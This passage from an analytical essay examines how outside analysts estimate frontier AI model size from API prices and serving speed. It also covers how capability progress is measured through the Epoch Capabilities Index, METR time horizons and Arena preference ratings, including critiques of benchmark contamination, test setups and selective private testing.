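An analyst also needs to know the provider's profit margin to infer model size from price. *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on a price-comparison site, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, and a "Contributor" version at $0.10 and $0.20. If the two versions share the same weights, as the names suggest, their output prices differ by a factor of about 21 for reasons other than model size.

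Competition affects prices too. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes Meta's entry into paid model access as an attempt to become a low-cost competitor. Many providers also charge different rates for different kinds of use. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026), Meta's Muse Ember costs $0.10 per million input tokens, or $0.004 if the tokens are already in the stored context, and all its rates triple for requests above 200,000 tokens.

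A model can become cheaper and faster because it is smaller or because it runs on better hardware. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4 and 4.1, then $5 and $25 from Opus 4.5 onward. Opus 4.5 also generated tokens faster. A reader of Nesov's estimates inferred from this that Opus 4.5 was much smaller. Nesov thinks Anthropic may have kept the same base model and moved it to better hardware, Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra systems, which became widely available during 2025.

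Nesov's calculation for Opus 4.8 starts with a guess of 650 billion active parameters. A Trainium 2 chip performs 1.3 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second and costs about $1.23 an hour. At 60% utilization, a million input tokens takes

(10⁶ × 2 × 650 × 10⁹) ÷ (1.3 × 10¹⁵ × 0.6) ≈ 1,670 chip-seconds,

or about $0.57. Output tokens, which depend more on memory bandwidth, come to about $9 per million. With a typical mix of tokens, most of them cached input, Anthropic's gross margin would be 83% to 84%. For Mythos 5, Nesov guessed 1.3 trillion active parameters and calculated costs of $0.79 and $12.50, against prices of $10 and $50, for a margin of 88% to 89%. These margins roughly agreed with claims by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

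The agreement gave little support to the assumed sizes, because the cost of input tokens depends on the ratio of size to utilization. At a given cost, a lower assumed utilization implies a proportionally smaller model. Nesov's revised guess for Opus 4.x, in the reply to backslashN, was 450 billion active parameters at perhaps 40% utilization. With those numbers, the same formula gives $0.59 per million input tokens, almost the same as before.

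Knowing the margin is of limited help when margins are this high, because a small error in the margin produces a large error in the estimated cost, and therefore in the estimated size. Nesov found that, at the original utilization, a model with 400 billion active parameters would earn a margin of 87% to 89%, only about five points more than the 650-billion-parameter model.

### The claim that frontier models had shrunk

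*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) is the best-known use of these methods. At the time, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil used an Epoch model of serving costs, assuming Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour, to estimate that a model would have to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion parameters in total, to match GPT-4o's speed and price. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

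Erdil guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters, because it ran at about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million output tokens. A highly optimized service might have broken even running the original GPT-4 at that speed and price, but Anthropic presumably charged a large markup, so Sonnet was probably much smaller than GPT-4.

Both estimates rely on outside analysts' figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4. But the general claim that models have shrunk is supported by two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2, which scored higher overall than the original GPT-4. Erdil attributed the shrinkage to demand for cheaper inference, which favors over-training, and to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

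Later estimates from factual knowledge and memorized text have not settled the size of GPT-4o. Nikolić's lower bound of 111 billion parameters is compatible with Erdil's estimate of 200 billion, but Li's first estimate of 720 billion is well outside Erdil's factor-of-two range. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) accepts that estimates based on serving costs can have a narrower range than those from knowledge probes, but points out that the error in serving-cost estimates comes from hardware, batching and software, which are unrelated to the model itself.

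Erdil didn't expect the shrinkage to last, and put an 80% probability on most of the next generation having more parameters than GPT-4. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are larger than GPT-4, at 3 trillion parameters by Musk's account, and GPT-4.5 probably is too. But the sizes of most other models from that generation are still secret, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the forecast was right.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

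Price is also a useful measure of progress without being converted into size. Epoch AI published the most widely cited study of this kind in 2025. For each of six benchmarks, its researchers set a threshold, such as GPT-4's score, and selected each model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model had. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these prices over time.

For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and Microsoft's Phi 4 beat its GPQA Diamond score for $0.12 per million in December 2024. The fitted price of matching GPT-4's score on that benchmark fell 40-fold a year. Across all benchmarks and score thresholds, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest declines began after January 2024, and using only data from then on raised the median to 200-fold.

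The study left out reasoning models, which generate far more tokens than other models, and treated models with the same benchmark score as equally capable. Developers can tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch has since warned that the study was unusually vulnerable to this.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest available prices between April 2024 and November 2025, then fitted

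log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a fixed score. The main analysis used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

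| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Any company can serve open-weight models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Gundlach and colleagues therefore interpret the last column, about threefold a year, as algorithmic progress. To remove hardware progress, they assumed that computing costs fall 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. But their source reports a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3, which would raise the 3.2 estimate to 3.5.

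The choice of models matters much more. With every open-weight model included, the hardware-adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond falls from 3.2 to 0.85, so a given score became slightly more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many developers are optimizing for things other than these benchmarks, such as speed. That is plausible, but the threefold rate then applies only to the best-value models.

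More recent figures are similar. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Token prices have fallen more slowly. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or fall 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. The models sold in each tier have also improved.

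### Price per token and cost per task

The price per token and the cost of a task can move in opposite directions. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score with about 5 million. Epoch AI calculates that the cost of reaching it fell about threefold, so the price per token nearly tripled.

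Meta's Muse Spark models show the reverse. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), version 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task in July 2026 on its Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests. In September, the company reported that version 1.3 cost $0.55 per task at unchanged token prices. Version 1.3 also scored about ten points higher, although revisions to the index may account for some of both increases.

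Long contexts also raise the cost of a task. In an example from Epoch AI, an Opus 5 request with 1,000 new input tokens, 1,000 output tokens and 100,000 tokens of cached context costs about $0.08. With 900,000 tokens of context, it would cost $0.48 at the same token prices.

A fair price comparison also has to count failed attempts. PitchBook (2026) multiplies the cost of one attempt by 1/p, the average number of attempts needed if each succeeds with probability p. Its sample task uses 60,000 input and 12,000 output tokens, which would cost about $0.48 on Meta's large Muse Wonder and $0.012 on the small Muse Ember. If Wonder succeeded 90% of the time and Ember 30%, a completed task would cost $0.53 on Wonder and $0.04 on Ember, and Ember's price advantage would shrink from 40-fold to 13-fold. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If Ember always solved the same 30% of tasks and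 never the others, retries would add to the cost without completing more tasks.

Meta released Wonder in October 2026 and Ember in November. The scores, costs per task and times below come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta* and use a newer, harder version of the index. The blended prices assume seven cached and two uncached input tokens for every output token.

| Model, at maximum reasoning effort | Index score | Blended price per million tokens | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
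|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $2.94 | $6.95 | 18.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | $0.78 | $2.39 | 15.1 |
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.07 | $0.14 | 4.2 |

Wonder costs about 40 times as much as Ember per token and 50 times as much per task, so it probably uses about a quarter more tokens. Spark 1.3 scores almost the same as Ember but costs 11 times as much per token and 17 times as much per task. The per-task costs are for each attempt, so they don't show what a completed task costs.

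Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) confirms that Ember is the smallest Muse model, but gives no parameter count. The figures in the table are a poor guide to how much smaller it is than Wonder. If Wonder writes a quarter more tokens and takes 4.3 times as long, it takes about 3.4 times as long per token. If both models run on the same number of chips, the estimate is that Wonder is 3.4 times as large. If Meta chose the number of chips for speed, the estimate under the square-root rule is 12 times. If both models had the same profit margin and utilization, the estimate from token prices would be 40 times. The speed measurements also vary. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026) recorded Artificial Analysis's figure for Ember as 3.1 minutes per task the day after its release, a quarter less than the later 4.2.

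### Cheaper models and the effect of scaling

The price of a fixed capability can fall even if developers need no less compute to create it, because they can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A tenfold fall in price could therefore come from larger training budgets, with no improvement in methods.

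Ember depends on a larger model. TrustList reports Meta's statement that Ember was the first model trained using Muse Wonder Full, the most capable version of Wonder. So some of the compute behind Ember's score went into a model that costs far more to run. For the same reason, Gundlach and colleagues' threefold rate can't be used as f, the efficiency factor for training. The rate counts distillation and over-training as algorithmic progress, although both can use more training compute.

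More efficient serving can lower prices without any change to the model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the industry's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore did about 1.8 times as much work.

Prices are more useful for checking whether a higher score came from spending more on inference. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast GPQA Diamond scores rose among the best-value models. Holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed lowered their estimate from 1.30 to 0.68 logits a year. This suggests that about half of the improvement came with higher inference spending, though the regression can't prove that the spending caused it. Among the seven models that set GPQA records, controlling for cost made no difference. For mathematics, it lowered the estimate only from 2.6 to 2.2.

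Model size can also change while the price stays the same. Opus 5 kept the $25 output price of Opus 4.8 and scored about five points higher on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) lists Opus 5 at 61. Anthropic may have trained a model of the same size for longer or with better methods, or it may have built a larger one and kept the price the same by using cheaper hardware or accepting a lower margin.

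## Measuring capability on a common scale

A gain from scaling is a difference between two scores, so both models need a score on the same scale. This is easy for models released in the same month but much harder for models released several years apart, because few tests are useful for both.

### Why single benchmarks wear out

A benchmark separates models only while their scores are well away from its floor and its ceiling. The floor is often above zero. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the example of multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing earns 25%. Analysts can correct for guessing by rescaling:

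corrected score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum score − guessing rate)

Correcting for guessing turns a raw score of 40% on a multiple-choice test with four options per question into 20%. The correction can't separate two models that are both guessing, or two that answer everything correctly, even if one used ten times the training compute of the other.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

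That score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A setup, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and sets how many steps it may take. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, by the figures Mowshowitz reports, so the choice of setup determines which model appears to be ahead. Older benchmarks have the same problem. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that many models' scores on this software test jumped when Epoch upgraded its testing method, although the models had not changed.

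Contamination is harder to detect. It occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data, so that a model can score well from memory. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to calculate how fast AI prices fell at constant quality. The rate was 0.73 log points a year, which means that prices roughly halved each year. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of the models (the agreement was 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but it moved the rate by 0.49 log points a year. Contamination had left the order of the models almost intact but badly distorted the distances between them, which are needed to measure capability gains.

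### Why steady gains can look sudden

Benchmark scores can also jump when the model has improved smoothly. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently, its chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the per-token loss by 0.34 and raises the score from 0.1% to 2.8%. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the loss by less, 0.25, but raises the score from 2.8% to 35%. Someone who saw only the scores would think the model had suddenly acquired an ability.

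Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict from scale because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the specific wrong options offered, as well as to the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve such tests. Compute predicted the probability of the correct answer fairly well, but the relationship weakened with each step in converting that probability to accuracy. The probabilities of the wrong options also change with scale. A model that raises its probability for the right answer from 20% to 30% still gets the question wrong if another option has 35%.

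Better metrics don't make every benchmark predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found a close fit to a simple scaling trend in only 39% of cases. Gadre and colleagues found that the average over their 17 benchmarks was more predictable than individual benchmarks, which is a good reason to combine many tests.

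### Item response theory and the ECI

A plain average won't work when models have taken different tests, because a model tested only on easy ones would come out ahead. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

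where a is the slope, which sets how sharply the test separates strong from weak models. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Solving for ability gives

ability = difficulty + (1/a) × ln(P / (1 − P)).

The last term contains the log-odds of the score. At 95% the odds are 19 to 1, and at 98% they are 49 to 1, so the log-odds rise from 2.94 to 3.89, a gain of 0.95. The same gain takes a model from 50%, where the log-odds are zero, to about 72%, so the two improvements are equal on this scale. The rise from 95% to 98% is much harder to detect, however. On a test of 100 questions, it is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference, while the rise from 50% to 72% is over three.

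Two tests can share a scale if at least one model has taken both. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1, and model A scores 90% on an old test and 25% on a new one. Its log-odds are 2.2 and −1.1, so the new test is 3.3 units harder. Model B has taken only the new test and scores 70%, which puts it 1.9 units above A. The formula predicts that B would score about 98% on the old test, without B having to take it.

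The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with 41 benchmarks, treating each benchmark as a single item and its percentage score as P. Real data don't fit perfectly, so Epoch looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Slopes vary widely between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, a puzzle test with a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A rise in score from 20% to 80% corresponds to a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A rise from 95% to 98% corresponds to a gain of about 12 points on WeirdML and 4.5 on ARC-AGI.

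The Llama 3.1 models can be used to test the scale because their training compute is public and they differ almost only in size and compute. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions have ECI scores of 115.3, 125.5 and 129.0. The table shows each gain per tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

| Scale | From 8B to 70B | From 70B to 405B | Second gain as a share of the first |
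|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, percentage points | 15.1 | 4.7 | 31% |
| MMLU, log-odds | 0.86 | 0.38 | 45% |
| ECI, points | 10.8 | 4.5 | 42% |

On all three scales, the second increase in compute produced a smaller gain than the first, though Meta's use of the largest model to improve the smaller ones may have exaggerated the difference. The size of the difference varies by scale. The gain in raw MMLU points shrank sharply, partly because of the test's ceiling. The ECI result also depends on the version of the index. With an earlier version, which gave the models 115.5, 125.1 and 127.7, the last figure in the table would be 33%.

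### How certain the scores are

The 90% intervals in the September data run from 120.1 to 127.3 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 124.7 to 130.8 for the 405B model. They overlap, even though the 405B model used six times as much compute. Epoch produced these intervals by bootstrapping, refitting the index to many random resamples of the data and measuring how much each score varies.

The width of the intervals depends heavily on which benchmarks a model has been tested on. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, shows why with a simplified model. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place a model at 161.6 ± 0.75 on the ECI, while a score of 95% would place it at 176 ± 4. The second estimate is less precise because a large difference in ability changes the score very little near the maximum. The most capable models are therefore the hardest to place until someone writes harder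 tests.

In November 2026, Epoch replaced the bootstrap with a Bayesian model. This method draws thousands of complete sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes, rather than finding one best value for each. Sets are drawn in proportion to how well they explain the data and fit the starting assumptions. To compare two AI models, an analyst can count the share of draws in which the first has the higher ability. Unlike a comparison of two separate intervals, this takes account of errors that the two models share, such as a misjudged difficulty on a test that both took. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists direct comparison and better-justified uncertainty estimates as the benefits of the change, though better-justified intervals are not necessarily narrower.

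The new method still depends on analysts' choices, such as how to record a perfect score (Tim H, 2026, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*). The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so a perfect score implies infinite ability unless the analyst lowers it slightly. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, recording the score as 99% puts the model 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and recording it as 99.9% puts it 33 points above. Scores on other benchmarks would moderate the estimate, but fewer of them can do so for a leading model. In an outside rebuild, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), four of the ten runs settled on a second solution, which moved the dates at which AI would overtake groups of human experts by months to years.

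### Time horizons

METR's time horizon puts models on a scale of human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which of the tasks each model completes. It then fits

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log h − log t)))

where t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, P is 50%, so the horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. This is the item response formula again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. The difference is that the difficulty comes from timing people, not from the models' own scores.

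METR's time horizons, as Epoch AI tabulates them, are about 2 seconds for GPT-2, 5 minutes for GPT-4, 1.5 hours for OpenAI's o3 and 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase a year. In 2026 it released version 1.1 of the measure, which added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. On the new data, horizons doubled about every four months for models from 2024 and 2025 (8-fold a year), and about every three months for those from 2025 alone (16-fold a year).

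The length of the longest tasks limits the time horizon that can be measured. When a model completes most of them, few tasks remain to show where its success rate falls to half. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 2.7 doublings above the bottom, or almost 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Measuring longer horizons requires finding tasks that take experts days or weeks, and paying experts to do them.

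The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve, which can produce odd results. If METR's data recorded Claude Opus 4.6 as passing all the short tasks that it failed, its estimated horizon would fall by about a quarter, because removing those failures makes the curve steeper and it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The horizon at 80% reliability depends on the curve even more, because METR read it off the same fit. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four reasonable statistical models fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts. A commenter replied that the early results, from GPT-2 onward, would probably rule out some of them.

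### The acceleration of 2024

Both measures suggest that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI fitted a straight line and a line with one bend to the scores of the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the bend, April 8, 2024 fit best, with scores rising 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. The bent line scored better (lower) on both, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. Epoch then repeated the comparison on 2,000 resampled sets of record-setting models. The bent line had the lower AIC in about 90% of them and the lower BIC in about 80%. That is decent evidence from 17 points, but the size of the change is uncertain. The 90% interval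 for the speedup runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the bend could fall anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. METR's time horizons showed a smaller speedup of 40%, with the bend in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test. It fitted eight curves to the early part of the record, measured how well each predicted the next six months, and repeated this as the record grew. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that goes to infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate lines for reasoning models and all other models predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well.

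This could explain why even the latest plausible date for the bend in the first analysis falls before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A continuous bent line can't represent a sudden jump, so a jump in late 2024 would move the bend to an earlier date.

The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a speedup could have gone undetected. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

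Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores were rising by 14 ECI points a year for the best reasoning models and 6 for the best non-reasoning models. The trend has held up or steepened since. It implied a score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Some of the difference from the projected score may come from the switch to the Bayesian method a week earlier.

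None of this means that a given increase in pretraining compute became more valuable in 2024. Reasoning models came with more reinforcement learning and more inference compute, and Epoch says it can't cleanly separate these changes.

### Whether a capability scale has units

A critic can accept all of these calculations and still deny that they measure a rate of progress. A thermometer's degrees correspond to something physical, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees can equal a rise from 20 to 30. The ECI has no comparable basis, so a rise from 130 to 140 equals one from 140 to 150 only under the assumed logistic formula. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Without the assumption that every benchmark follows the same shape, the data determine only the order of the models.

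The two main scales show much the same progress in different units. ECI scores have risen along roughly straight lines while time horizons have grown exponentially, and the ECI closely tracks the *logarithm* of the horizon. If hours were the right unit, the step from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes in METR's revised data) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5, which few people believe. The logarithm seems more natural, partly because the time people take over a task also tends to vary by multiples, but this argument rests on plausibility.

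The choice of unit can reverse a conclusion about scaling. Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the last, have time horizons of 1, 10 and 50 minutes. Returns are growing if gains are measured in minutes (9, then 40) but shrinking if they are measured in doublings (3.3, then 2.3).

Critics also suspect that the tests themselves produced part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average, and many of them test the kind of reasoning that the new models were trained for. In METR's suite, the easiest quarter of the tasks comes mostly from a separate set of very short software actions, and scores began rising faster at about the point where models finished those and moved on to longer tasks. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady improvement would look like a speedup. The two measures would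 then share a distortion, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that the acceleration was real.

Epoch AI says the ECI is in theory linear in capability, but accepts that other things people care about may not be linear in the ECI. The model estimates a slope for each benchmark, so steeper benchmarks alone should not produce a false acceleration if the common logistic shape is about right. The overall trend also doesn't depend on the exact spacing between scores, since plotting models by rank instead of score gives a similar graph, with a correlation of about 0.97. The critics can answer that rank depends on how often companies release models, and that a similar graph is not enough to settle whether the trend line bends.

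WeirdML has a shallow slope and shows no acceleration, as the critics would predict, but Epoch's explanation predicts the same result, so WeirdML doesn't settle the dispute. Refitting the index with differently shaped curves, or scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model itself, would be more informative.

The objection does not apply to some questions about scaling. If a model trained with new methods at 10²⁵ FLOP matches one trained with old methods at 10²⁶, the efficiency factor f is ten on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Measuring progress in effective compute therefore avoids the problem of units, but it requires known compute and a family of models trained with the old methods that reaches the new model's capability. The units still affect whether the next tenfold increase in compute will appear to bring as large a gain as the last one.

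Asking about a specific result may be more useful than asking for an overall score. Epoch AI converts each ECI value back into expected scores on particular benchmarks, and a buyer or regulator can ask whether a model can do a certain job. A high ECI score doesn't guarantee that it can. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

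### Inference compute and test setup

Extra inference compute can raise a model's ECI score as much as a large increase in training compute. For example, a second attempt at each problem can raise a benchmark score from 50% to 75%. This increases the log-odds by 1.1, which corresponds to 5.2 ECI points on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope. That is slightly more than the Llama 3.1 family gained per tenfold increase in training compute between its two largest models.

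DeepSeek's models are a real case with fairly well-documented compute. DeepSeek built R1, its reasoning model, on the base model of V3. Epoch AI estimates total training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, an increase of 18%. At the rates in the Llama table, that much extra pretraining would add 0.3 to 0.8 points, but R1 scores 6.6 points higher than V3. The gain came from reinforcement learning and the long written reasoning it taught the model to produce, and we can't tell from the two scores how much each contributed.

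Inference compute also affects the frontier trend. Five of the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data are "pro" versions, which spend more computation on each answer and presumably share their weights with the standard version. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points above GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.0 points above GPT-5.5. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the standard version's score rose by 8.7 points and the pro version's by 11.4, so about a quarter of the pro version's gain came from the widening gap between the two.

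Evaluators can report scores at a fixed cost. Suppose an old model scores 50% at $1 per task, and a new one scores 58% at $1 and 70% at $8. The headline gain is 20 points, but the gain at equal cost is 8. A curve of score against cost is better than a single comparison, because some models keep improving with more spending and others stop early. Evaluators should measure cost per task rather than per token, since Zhu found that completed tasks had stopped getting cheaper even while token prices fell.

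Dollars are an imperfect unit for studying scaling because hardware prices and profit margins change. Holding the number of tokens fixed avoids this, but a larger model uses more compute per token. Inference FLOP would be the best unit, but outsiders can't calculate it without the active parameter count. In practice, an evaluator can report both tokens and dollars, along with the number of attempts and the tools allowed.

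The setup needs the same care. A single standard scaffold makes results comparable but may suit one company's models better than another's. Letting each developer tune its own shows what a model can do at its best, but then the score partly measures the developer's engineering. Publishing both, as with Astra on ARC-AGI-3, lets readers see the size of the difference. With enough results, analysts could also add a term for the setup to the item response formula:

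P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability + setup effect − difficulty)))

To estimate the setup effect, analysts need some models that evaluators have run in more than one setup. The formula also assumes that a setup helps every model equally. A scaffold adapted for one company's models probably doesn't, so analysts would need to estimate a separate effect for each developer, which would take many more test runs.

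## User reports, preference votes and usage data

Benchmarks mostly use tasks that are easy to grade, so they leave out much of what people use AI for. Someone who works with a model every day learns whether it can keep track of a long project or write code that colleagues will accept. Users also test the whole service, including the instructions, filters and hardware around the model, and they sometimes notice faults there before the company does.

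User reports are weak evidence about scaling, partly because the people who give them are unusual. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who used AI more reported larger gains. Users' impressions also change even when the model stays the same, because the excitement of a new model fades and people give it harder work. If a user moves from tasks where the model succeeds 90% of the time to tasks where it succeeds 70% of the time, failures become three times as common.

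Two people using the same model name may be using different systems, because they chose different reasoning settings or because the provider serves them differently. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the weights, system prompts, safety filters and serving software among the things a provider can change without changing the name.

### How votes become ratings

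Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, collects users' preferences in a more controlled way. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Hiding the names keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that the resulting scores were affecting billions of dollars of investment.

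Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

This formula has the same form as the item response formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an opponent in place of a test. The fitted ratings are those that make the recorded votes most probable. With a 100-point gap, the higher-rated model should win about 64% of the votes (1/(1 + 10^−0.25) ≈ 0.64). With a 400-point gap, it should win about 91%.

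Preference votes can rank two models that were never matched directly. If voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A is rated 70 Elo points above B. If they also prefer B to C 60% of the time, A is rated 141 points above C and should win 69% of votes between the two. This assumes preferences are transitive, which may not hold if the models are good at different things.

The rating gap between two models also depends on what people ask. Suppose a new model gives a clearly better answer on 10% of prompts, wins all of those votes and splits the rest evenly. It wins 55% of votes overall, a lead of 35 rating points. If users asked harder questions and the new model was clearly better on 30% of them, it would win 65% and lead by 108 points. A large increase in training compute could produce a small rating gain because most prompts were already easy for the older model.

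### Private testing and the Arena's reply

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million Arena votes on 243 models and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest score will usually be partly due to luck, so the published rating will be too high.

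Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena to measure the effect of luck. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was within the expected statistical error, but a company that can choose between the two scores will choose the higher one.

The two sides disagree about how large the advantage is. Using simulations, Singh and colleagues estimate in one passage that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena objected that these estimates depend on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers had chosen that amount arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

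Arena's figure looks about right for the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points, and the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high on average. New votes would correct that error, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of choosing a version that voters really prefer. Arena considers it good to help companies find such versions. This is still a problem for anyone studying scaling, because a company can raise its rating this way without more pretraining.

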